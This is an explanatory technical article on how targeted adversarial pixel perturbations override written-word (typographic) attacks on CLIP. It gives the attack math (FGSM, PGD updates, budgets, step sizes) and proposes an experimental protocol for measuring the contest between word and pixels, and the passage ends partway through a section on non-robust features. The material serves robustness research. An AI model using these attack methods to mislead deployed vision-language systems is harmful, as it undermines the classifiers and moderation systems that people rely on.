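# How imperceptible pixel changes override written words in CLIP-style models, and how to find the mechanism

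## How CLIP classifies an image, and two ways to mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) measures how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the model in January 2021. It has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence. Many other systems now use CLIP as a component. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) lists uses in image retrieval, image generators, large vision-language models, healthcare, remote sensing and content moderation.

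Two well-known ways to make CLIP misclassify an image are to write a word on the pictured object and to change the pixel values by amounts too small to see. When an image contains both, the pixel changes tend to determine CLIP's classification. Why this happens is an open question.

### Training and scoring

OpenAI trained the two encoders together on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. At each step the model receives a batch of N image–caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image embedding and every text embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Only N of the N² combinations are true pairs, and training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs come out more similar than the mismatched ones. Write $I_i$ and $T_j$ for the embeddings of image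 i and caption j, each rescaled to length one, and τ for a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss for image i is then

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\tau\, I_i \cdot T_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\tau\, I_i \cdot T_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all N captions j in the batch, and a second term does the same for each caption against all the images.

Any feature of an image that helps identify its caption lowers this loss, whether it is a shape, a texture or writing. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, which is probably how CLIP learned to read. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read.

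Zero-shot classification reuses the same matching to sort images into classes that the user makes up on the spot. The machine-learning researcher Stanislav Fort, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, a blog post of January 2021, sets out the procedure. The user encodes the image, encodes a text for each candidate class (the bare name, or a phrase such as "a photo of a truck"), compares the image embedding with each text embedding, and takes the class with the highest similarity. To get probabilities, one multiplies each cosine by the scale, which is about 100 in the released models, and applies the softmax function. With $s_c$ for the scaled cosine of class c, which is that class's score,

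$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

The method is called zero-shot because the model needs no training on the classes in question. OpenAI reported that CLIP matches ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in accuracy on the ImageNet photograph dataset without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

An invented example shows how sensitive the last step is. Take a picture of a cat with the word TRUCK pasted onto it, and suppose that an attacker wants CLIP to answer "dog". Cat is then the depicted class, truck the written class and dog the target class. Suppose further that the cosines are 0.29 for truck, 0.25 for cat and 0.22 for dog, and that the attack raises dog to 0.33 and leaves the others alone. (A real attack would shift all three.)

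| Class | Cosine before | Probability before | Cosine after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck (written) | 0.29 | 98.1% | 0.29 | 1.8% |
| cat (depicted) | 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.25 | 0.03% |
| dog (target) | 0.22 | 0.09% | 0.33 | 98.2% |

The attack has reduced the angle between the image embedding and the text embedding for "dog" only from about 77 degrees to about 71, but the classification has changed completely because CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100 before applying softmax. Without this scaling, softmax would have given truck, cat and dog probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32% before the attack. With it, each difference of 0.01 in cosine multiplies the ratio of two probabilities by about 2.7, so a lead of 0.04 makes one class about 55 times as probable as another. A class can therefore have a reported probability of 98% even when its cosine is only slightly higher than the others.

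The quantity to watch is the margin, the target class's score minus the written class's score:

$$m = 100\; I \cdot (T_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{written}})$$

In the example, it goes from −7 to +4, and the attack overrides the written word when this value becomes positive. For CLIP to choose the target, the target must also score higher than the depicted class and any others on the list. Changing the picture does not change the text embeddings, so both kinds of attack work only by moving the single vector $I$.

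### Inside the image encoder

One family of CLIP models uses a vision transformer as its image encoder. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced this design, which takes the transformer from language processing and treats pieces of an image like words.

The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 49 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, and 196 if each is 16 pixels wide. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (of 768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the encoder adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image. Its final state becomes the image embedding.

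The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size, each with two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, also 12 per layer. For each position, a head computes weights over all positions, takes the weighted average of a linear transformation of the vectors there, and adds the result to the vector at the original position. In effect, a head copies information from some positions to others. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. Any information the class token contains about a particular image must therefore have reached it through attention heads. If CLIP's embedding reflects the word TRUCK, some heads carried that information to the class token from the patches where the word appears, perhaps by way of other patches.

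Neither part replaces the vectors it works on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write a layer as two additions,

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

where $z_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, MSA for the attention heads together, and LN for a normalisation that gives each vector a standard size before a head or MLP receives it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The class token's vector after the last layer is thus its starting value plus one contribution from every head and one from every MLP, which makes it possible to ask how much each of them added. There is a complication at the very end. A final normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation before CLIP projects the result into the space that images and texts share. The divisor depends on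 the whole vector, so the effect of one head on the score depends somewhat on what all the others have added.

The ResNet versions of CLIP instead use a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image and produces a grid of feature vectors. Goh and colleagues describe how a single attention layer, guided by the average of these vectors, combines them into one vector without a class token.

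### Typographic attacks

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and gave CLIP a photograph of it. CLIP had classified the bare apple correctly, but it classified the labeled apple as an iPod "with near certainty", as Rohin Shah wrote in his review of the work for the Alignment Newsletter. OpenAI called this a typographic attack, in which someone misleads the model by putting a readable word into the image. The attacker needs only pen and paper and the knowledge that the model can read text in images.

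To measure how often written words mislead CLIP, Goh and colleagues automated the procedure, overlaying a short text eight times at fixed positions on ImageNet photographs. When they added "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top prediction changed from chihuahua at 17.5% to pizza at 83.7%, and chihuahua fell to 1.5%. Across 1,000 photographs, "trash" changed the top class to waste container in 95.4% of cases, "shark" changed it to great white shark in 62.2%, and "meow" changed it to Siamese cat in 46.5%. Each text altered about 8% of the pixels. These rates come from one ResNet version of CLIP and from linear probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained on CLIP's internal features, so they may not hold for zero-shot classification with a vision transformer. They do show that the effect varies greatly from word to word and that the word need not name a class, since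 "meow" works by association. Goh and colleagues trace this to neurons that respond to a concept in both pictured and written form. The term "written class" is therefore exact only when the word names one of the available classes, as TRUCK does.

Experimenters usually paste words onto images digitally. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested whether these words affect models the same way physical ones do, using a benchmark that first appeared as *SCAM* (2025). It contains photographs with real misleading words in the scene, versions with those words removed, and versions with the words simulated digitally. The simulated words misled the models as effectively as the real ones, which makes the effect easier to study at scale.

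Shah warned against concluding from the apple example that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod, because the model had to choose one name from a fixed list, and the list had no entry for an apple with a piece of paper on it. In the invented example above, adding a fourth caption, "a cat with the word truck on it", with a cosine of 0.33, would give that caption 98% of the probability. The writer Gwern Branwen gave Shah's guess some support by pointing him to demonstrations in which better-worded captions made the attack much less effective. In those cases, at least, the embedding still held information about the apple even when the written word determined the label. The class probabilities do not show whether that information remains, nor whether information about the word remains after a successful pixel attack.

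### Pixel attacks

Pixel attacks predate CLIP by several years. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which distinguishes them from random noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the same idea with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, though the network classifies only one correctly.

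The attacks that matter here are targeted, which means that the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. As *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) defines it, a targeted attack on an image x looks for a perturbation δ such that the model assigns x + δ to the target class t, subject to

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any colour value of any pixel. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

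To find δ, the attacker uses the model's gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the image would make the target class more probable. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes the two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes the whole image in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. It is slower but finds stronger attacks.

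Neither method requires much adaptation for CLIP. In zero-shot classification, CLIP gives each class name in a list a probability, as any other classifier would, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the target class's probability back through the image encoder to the pixels. Fort did this in his January 2021 post and typically raised that probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

A pixel attack normally requires the model's weights, which the attacker uses to compute the gradient. OpenAI has published CLIP's weights. A typographic attack requires neither weights nor a computer, and Goh and colleagues remark that a six-year-old could carry one out, but it only works on models that respond to writing.

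### The two together

Later in March 2021, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* applied a pixel attack to images that already carried a misleading word. The attack overrode both the picture and the word, making the model predict a third class. The published result leaves open what happens inside the image encoder when the margin turns positive, even though the word remains perfectly legible to a person. Shah summarised the result in the same issue of his newsletter and suggested it as a challenge for researchers who study the inner workings of networks.

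There are three possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The perturbation may stop information about the word from reaching the class token (reading blocked). It may act on the heads that carry written words to the class token, so that they carry "dog" instead of "truck" (reading redirected). Or information about "truck" may reach the class token much as before but be outweighed by evidence for "dog" from elsewhere in the image (reading outweighed). All three could produce the same cosines and the same 98%, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the encoder.

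## Reproducing the effect and measuring its size

Fort's two 2021 blog posts show in a handful of worked examples that pixel changes can override a pasted word, but they don't report how often the attack succeeds or how large the changes have to be. Researchers have since measured how well CLIP withstands pixel attacks on ordinary pictures without pasted words. Anyone comparing the three explanations will need to measure these attacks on pictures with pasted words, at several sizes of pixel change, because a mechanism that matters when pixels can change by up to 8/255 may not matter when the limit is 1/255.

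### Fort's experiments

Fort used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. He gave CLIP the bare class names as candidate texts, and CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly.

Fort's attack lowered the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability, and usually took fewer than 100 steps. He set the learning rate, which scales each step, to 0.1. He says he picked this value at random and that it worked well enough.

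For the March experiments, he wrote the class names by hand on paper, cropped them out as image files and pasted these "stickers" onto the photographs digitally. He began with stickers that named the correct class. With them, CLIP classified all 10,000 test images correctly, including the 1,263 it had got wrong without them. One of these was a frog that CLIP had classified as a bird. The FROG sticker corrected the mistake, but a small pixel change then made CLIP classify the image as "automobile" with high confidence, even though the picture and the word both indicated a frog.

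He went on to stickers that contradicted the picture. A DEER sticker turned a bird into a deer, and a pixel attack on the combined image turned it into an automobile at 98%. The change was hard to see without subtracting one image from the other. (Fort also tried confining the attack to the sticker and moving attacked stickers to new pictures, which bears on whether the model can still read the word.)

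Fort concluded that the attack is as easy with a sticker as without one. His examples make this plausible, but he doesn't compare step counts or perturbation sizes for the two cases. The perfect accuracy with correct stickers doesn't show whether he is right, because accuracy depends only on which class ranks first on unperturbed images. Resistance to attack depends on how far that class leads and how fast pixel changes can reduce the lead.

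In another experiment, Fort alternated the two methods. A TRUCK sticker on an image of a cat shifted part of the model's probability from cat to truck. A pixel attack then made the model confidently classify the image as a dog. He added another TRUCK sticker, attacked again, and so on, and each time the classification followed the most recent change. Fort had hoped for more stability, but the result is less surprising given that a new sticker covers some of the altered pixels and changes the image for which he had computed the rest.

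In the January post, Fort also tested whether an attack depends on the exact wording of the target. He altered an image of an airplane until CLIP classified it as a frog, then replaced the ten class names with near-synonyms, and CLIP classified the same image as a toad. Looser descriptions worked too, though much less well. An airplane image altered towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the original matched "vehicle that flies in the air". *CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) used generative models to search for pictures that fool CLIP, and similarly found that pictures tuned to a few captions can also match many related ones.

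Text embeddings of related words tend to lie close together, so an attack that moves the image embedding towards "frog" will usually move it towards "toad" as well, whatever features it uses. This weaker explanation fits the synonym result as well as Fort's, which is that the altered image really looks like a frog to the model. The test also compared "toad" with only nine unrelated descriptions.

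### What the posts leave out

Neither post names the image encoder. Fort's accuracy is close to the 88.06% that *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, a Base-size vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. But *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports 85.12% for unmodified CLIP on the same dataset. Caption wording and image preprocessing can move the figure by a few points, so Fort's accuracy isn't enough to identify the encoder.

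The posts also don't state a limit on the size of the perturbation. The March post says several tests used "the same" budget but never gives its value. Following the gradient with a fixed learning rate doesn't limit the size by itself, so the claim that the changes are imperceptible is based on how the published examples look.

Fort also doesn't say whether he attacked the images before or after enlarging them. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and CLIP's usual input is 224 pixels wide. An attacker controls 3,072 colour values in the small image and 150,528 in the enlarged one, 49 times as many, which allows much finer patterns. A handwritten word would be hard to read at 32 pixels, which suggests that Fort enlarged the images first. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) attacks the preprocessed image, so that differences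 between preprocessing pipelines can't affect its comparison of models.

Fort does not report a success rate. He writes that he found it "generally very easy" to change one class to another, but this is an impression from an unstated number of trials. His settings may be in the code notebooks he published with the posts. Measuring a success rate over many images would require a new run.

### How small a budget is enough

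The size of the effect is well documented for pictures without a pasted word. Xing and colleagues attacked undefended CLIP on 16 datasets, using ten steps of projected gradient descent and changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. For comparison, they added random noise of up to 4/255 to the unattacked pictures. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified correctly.

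| Dataset | Unaltered | Random noise, up to 4/255 | Pixel attack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12 | 81.18 | 0.74 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 96.40 | 95.85 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 59.34 | 1.15 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.66 | 86.61 | 14.67 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.59 | 53.24 | 0.03 |
| Average of all 16 | 61.51 | 61.61 | 2.70 |

At 4/255 the average under attack fell to 0.09%. Noise four times as large as the smaller attack did almost no harm. The average slightly understates the harm from noise, because CLIP for some reason did better on the noisy satellite images in EuroSAT. Without EuroSAT, noise still lowers the average only from 62.8% to 62.2%.

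CLIP probably has almost no resistance even on clear pictures of objects, although 11% of the STL-10 images survived. Naghavian and Tavassolipour reproduce results from Yu and colleagues (2024) for the same unmodified model under three attacks, all at 1/255. On STL-10, CLIP kept 26.11% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, 10.59% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the difference between class scores, and 0.03% under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that need no hand-tuned step size. The averages over 15 datasets were 5.14%, 2.45% and 0.09%. Most of the images that survived the first two attacks could therefore be misclassified after a change within the same limit, but those attacks failed to find it.

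Unlike Fort's, these attacks were untargeted, so they succeeded if CLIP chose any wrong class. Making it choose a specific class is harder, and doing so against a written word may be harder still. The figures therefore show that CLIP is extremely sensitive at 1/255, but not that 1/255 is enough to override the word on a sticker.

### Measuring the contest between word and pixels

What follows is a proposal, built from settings that published studies have used separately. The attack is projected gradient descent, aimed at the target class. Let $x$ be the picture with the sticker already on it, scaled so that colour values run from 0 to 1, and let $\delta_k$ be the perturbation after k steps. Each step is

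$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta_k)\big)$$

where $J$ is the quantity to increase and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change for each colour value, so every value moves by the same amount. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then sets any entry beyond ±ε back to the limit and makes sure that $x+\delta$ stays between 0 and 1.

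Fort's choice for $J$ was in effect the log-probability of the target. Its gradient with respect to the image embedding, leaving aside the rescaling to length one, is

$$\nabla_I \log p_t = 100\,\Big(T_t - \sum_k p_k T_k\Big)$$

While CLIP gives the written class nearly all the probability, the sum is almost equal to $T_{\text{written}}$, so the attack optimizes the margin directly. Once the target has nearly all the probability, the sum approaches $T_t$ and the gradient shrinks towards zero. An attack that follows the plain gradient therefore stalls soon after it succeeds. For comparing margins at a fixed budget, a better choice of $J$ is the target's score minus the highest competing score, because its slope doesn't shrink as the target's lead grows.

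A write-up of the attack should give the budget, the number of steps and the step size. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) does this well in its supplement, which specifies the ViT-B/32 encoder, a budget of 4/255, ten steps of 1/255 and a fixed random seed. For a targeted attack, it is safer to use more, smaller steps. The values below should be adequate for a first run.

| Setting | Proposed values |
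|---|---|
| Encoders | ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14, ResNet-50 |
| Budget ε, in units of 1/255 | 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Sticker area | 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture |
| Sticker content | the written class; blank paper; no sticker |
| Steps | 100 steps of ε/4, from five random starting points |
| Resolution attacked | the model's input size, after resizing |

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of ε/4. The range of budgets should start low, because undefended CLIP has already lost nearly all its accuracy at 1/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) sweeps from 1/255 to 32/255, a range that suits testing defences. Two other evaluations support using small budgets and several encoders. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains and evaluates at 1/255 and 2/255,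 and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) covers Base and Large vision transformers and a ResNet-50.

Using CIFAR-10 allows a comparison with Fort's results. Its ten classes give 720 ordered combinations of depicted, written and target class, and a run should sample them evenly, since a cat may be much easier to turn into a dog than into a ship. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes two sets of larger photographs that include real writing. RTA-100 has 1,000 typographic attacks, some synthetic and some real, across 100 categories, and Disentangling has 171 images of everyday objects with sticky notes on them.

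The main comparison should include only pictures that CLIP classifies correctly without the sticker and assigns to the written class with it. Otherwise the word has no clear effect for the pixel changes to override. The number of excluded pictures is also worth reporting, because it shows how strong the stickers were.

For each remaining picture, one can search for the smallest budget at which the target comes first, ε*. The difference

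$$\Delta\varepsilon = \varepsilon^*(\text{word}) - \varepsilon^*(\text{blank sticker})$$

then measures how much extra pixel change the attacker needs because of the writing. The blank sticker matters here because a larger sticker also hides more of the object, and without it the sweep would mix up the two effects. If Δε stays near zero at every sticker size, Fort was right that the word gives no protection. If it grows steadily with the sticker, the word does resist, and the attack wins only because its budget is ample. An attack that fails doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists, so each ε* is an upper bound.

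The random-noise control should match the attack in size. The repeated sign steps tend to push the change in each colour value to +ε or −ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly from between those limits has a root-mean-square size of only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58ε. A fair control therefore adds or subtracts the full ε at random, with equal probability, for each colour value. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, raised uniform noise as far as 48/255 and found that accuracy on unattacked pictures fell only gradually, which suggests that the control will have little effect. If it also leaves the written class on top, the attack must succeed because of its direction, not its size alone.

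Random noise lacks the spatial patterns of an attack, so a second control would use perturbations computed against a different network. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations made to fool other classifiers still measurably shift CLIP's image embedding, and they used this shift to detect attacks. The same run could easily test whether these perturbations also change the winner between a written word and a chosen target.

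### Making the contest fairer

The claim that pixels beat text rests on comparing a tailored attack with an untailored one. The pixel attacker uses the model's gradient to adjust 150,528 numbers over 100 steps for one picture and one list of classes. Nobody tunes the sticker's wording, lettering or position to the picture, or changes them in response to the attacker. Untuned words are fairly weak on average. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, reports that written words in the SCAM benchmark lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. The pixel attacks above left CLIP with almost no accuracy.

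One remedy is to optimise the sticker too. An experimenter could try every combination of five wordings, ten positions, five sizes and four typefaces, for a total of 1,000 stickers per picture, and keep the one with the highest score for the written class. A published system called SceneTAP does something similar, using a language model to choose the text and the position where it would be most misleading. *Not What You Asked For* reports that SceneTAP misled leading models even in physical scenes.

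The opposite remedy is to restrict the pixel attack. The experimenter could compute one perturbation on a training set of pictures and apply it unchanged to new ones, much as one sticker works on many objects, or compute it on one encoder and test it on another. If the perturbation still overrides the written words under these conditions, the result would reflect more about CLIP and less about the advantage of having the gradient.

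The order of moves matters as well. Write $m(w, \delta)$ for the margin with sticker $w$ and perturbation $\delta$. The pixel attacker wants it high and whoever places the sticker wants it low. A general inequality then holds:

$$\max_\delta \min_w m(w,\delta) \;\le\; \min_w \max_\delta m(w,\delta)$$

On the left, the attacker commits to a perturbation before the sticker is chosen in response, while on the right the attacker sees the sticker first, which can never be worse for the attacker. Fort's main experiments all use the order on the right. His alternating sequence includes both orders, and the last move won every time. A proper test of the left-hand side would train a perturbation to withstand many possible stickers, then add a sticker that was not used in training and leave its pixels unperturbed.

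### How a reproduction can mislead

Saving an attacked image as an 8-bit file may destroy the attack, because the file stores each colour value as a whole number. If the original image has whole-number values, changes of less than half a level vanish and the saved image is identical to the original. Attacks with a budget of 1/4 or 1/2 of 1/255 may therefore work only before the image is saved. At larger budgets, rounding acts more like weak noise, which these attacks seem to tolerate. Xing and colleagues found that small random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, and called this "false stability". *Beyond False Stability* shows that the pattern reverses under strong noise, which restores much of the lost accuracy. Heavy compression might do the same. The simplest safeguard is to save every attacked image without compression, reload it and classify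 the reloaded version.

Resizing can also break an attack computed on the 224-pixel input. If someone saves the image at another size and sends it through CLIP's preprocessing again, interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which may remove the effect. To claim that an attack works on an original photograph, the attacker has to include the resizing step when computing the gradient.

Experimenters can easily apply the pixel limit in the wrong units, because CLIP's preprocessing subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.27. A limit of 4/255 applied after this step allows changes of only about 1/255 in the original picture. Two laboratories could therefore report the same limit while one allowed changes nearly four times as large as the other's.

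A weak attack can make the word look stronger than it is. In the STL-10 results above, 26% of images survived 100 steps of one method, while almost none survived another. One possible cause is a step size equal to the whole budget, which Naghavian and Tavassolipour use in their evaluations. Each colour value can then only jump between the middle and the limits of its range. Before concluding that a sticker resisted the attack, one should double the number of steps, try smaller steps and run the targeted form of AutoAttack on the images that survived.

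A short list of classes, by contrast, makes the attack look more complete than it is. Shah's caution about the "iPod" apple also applies to CIFAR-10, where the target has to beat only nine other names. Adding the 1,000 ImageNet class names and captions that mention both the object and the word would show whether the target still wins against stronger alternatives. The larger list would also improve the synonym test, which should add "toad" to the existing names and many distractors instead of replacing one set of ten names with another.

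Published examples may also have been chosen because they worked. With 1,000 pictures chosen in advance, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether a larger sticker makes a practical difference.

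## Why a change too small to see can outweigh a word

A pixel attack can change all 150,528 colour values of CLIP's usual input at once. Each change barely affects the scores, but the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each value so that the effects add up instead of cancelling. A short calculation shows how large the total effect can get, and why a sticker naming the correct class can give perfect accuracy but hardly any protection against the attack. The reason CLIP responds so strongly to such patterns is less settled.

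### Adding up small effects

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to colour value i, which is how fast the margin rises as that value increases. Colour values run from 0 to 1. To first order, that is, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant over the change, a perturbation δ moves the margin by

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between −ε and +ε. The best choice is +ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, so that every term favours the target:

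$$\Delta m_{\max} \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why even simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples. The sum grows with the number of inputs, while the limit on the change to each input stays at ε.

Random changes of the same size move the margin much less. If each colour value goes up or down by ε at random, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. When all n gradients have the same size, the attack moves the margin $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the noise does, or about 388 times as far for 150,528 values. Unequal gradients give a smaller factor, about 310 if they follow a bell curve. A factor in the hundreds is enough to explain why, in Xing and colleagues' tests, noise of up to 4/255 hardly affected CLIP while attacks of 1/255 ruined its accuracy.

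### High accuracy with little robustness

Suppose the written class leads the target by a gap G, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The attack has to close this gap, so the smallest sufficient budget is roughly

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \frac{G}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

A sticker can therefore put the correct class much further ahead than accuracy requires and still give little protection if the sum is large.

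Suppose the absolute values of the margin's gradient sum to 5,000 across all the colour values in an image. Changing a single colour value by one grey level (1/255) then moves the margin by about 0.00013 on average, but changing all of them by one grey level in the best directions moves it by nearly 20. Suppose also that "frog" leads "automobile" by 3 on a photograph of a frog, and that adding a FROG sticker widens the lead to 10. The sticker makes "frog" 22,000 times as probable as "automobile", up from 20 times. However, the change per colour value needed to erase the lead rises only from 0.15 to 0.51 grey levels, and both changes are invisible. This would explain how Fort's correct stickers could produce perfect accuracy on images that remained easy to attack.

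A better sticker would not help much, because the size of the gap is limited. The gap is 100 times the difference between two cosines, so it can't exceed 100 times the distance between the two text embeddings. If the cosine between those embeddings is 0.8, the largest possible gap is 63, and the attacker would need only 3.2 grey levels to overcome it.

In the same example, a sticker that covers a tenth of the picture and changes the colour values there by 0.5 on average makes a total change of about 7,500, compared with about 300 for a perturbation of 0.51 grey levels across the whole picture. Yet the perturbation moves the margin by 10 and the sticker moves it by only 7, because the attacker's pixel changes only have to follow the gradient, while the sticker's pixels have to form letters.

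If the attacker could change only a tenth of the colour values, the sum would shrink to about a tenth and the required budget would grow from 0.51 to about 5 grey levels. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports a predictable trade-off of this kind for attacks confined to part of the input space. It therefore also matters whether Fort attacked his images before or after enlarging them. If enlarging repeats each pixel 49 times, changing a pixel in the small image moves all 49 copies in the same direction, even where their gradients have opposite signs. If the signs within each block were random, attacking the small image would require about nine times the budget needed for the enlarged one.

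A sticker may change the sum, because writing may make the model more or less sensitive to the rest of the picture. An experimenter could measure the gap and the sum with one gradient computation for each version of the picture (with the word, with blank paper and with no sticker). If the word widens the gap but doesn't change the sum, the formula predicts how much extra budget the attacker should need, and the experimenter can test that prediction by searching for the smallest successful budget.

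### Where the estimate fails

The gradient changes as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's class scores for a handwritten digit against ε and found that the scores followed straight segments, but their network was built from piecewise linear units. CLIP's vision transformer contains softmax functions and normalisations, which are curved. To test the formula on CLIP, one can compute the gradient once, move the image in steps along the gradient's signs, and compare the actual margin with the straight line that the formula predicts. Projected gradient descent may change the margin by more or less than the line predicts.

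The estimate also considers only two classes, and the best direction for raising "dog" above "truck" differs from the best one for raising it above "cat". Goodfellow and colleagues describe a related problem. Adding up the sizes of a network's weights overestimates how far an attack could move its output, especially in deep networks, because a single perturbation usually can't line up with every weight vector at once. When they penalised the first layer's weights during training, a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the error above 5%, whereas training on attacked images worked well with ε at 0.25.

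Colour values already at 0 or 1 can move only one way, so roughly half of the attacker's preferred changes would be impossible on a purely black-and-white sticker. If the sticker covers a tenth of the picture, this would reduce the sum by only about 5%. Saving the picture as an 8-bit file would matter more, since it would erase a change of 0.15 grey levels.

### Many small linear effects

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Designers favour nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. Their evidence is that the fast gradient sign method, which applies the formula above in a single step, works on networks with many layers. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1, it made one convolutional network misclassify 87% of images, with an average probability of 97% on the wrong answers. That ε is far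 larger than the values that defeat CLIP.

Another experiment tested whether the direction of the change is what matters. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack lowered that error rate only to 86.2%, while training on attacked images lowered it to 17.9%.

High dimensionality can't be the whole explanation, because visible differences between pictures also involve thousands of pixels, and their effects can add up in the same way. An imperceptible attack works because the model responds strongly to patterns that barely show in ordinary photographs. Linearity explains how those responses add up but not why training produces them.

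In a strictly linear model, the word and the perturbation would contribute separately to the margin. The word would contribute exactly as much as before, so the perturbation could override it only by outweighing it. But CLIP is not linear, so the perturbation may be steadily weakening the signal from the word even if the margin rises in a straight line as ε grows. A straight line in the plot would therefore not favour outweighing over the other explanations.

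### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that sensitivity to tiny pixel changes comes from the training data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them.

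They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

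Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, or fragile, because an attacker can make it count against the correct label.

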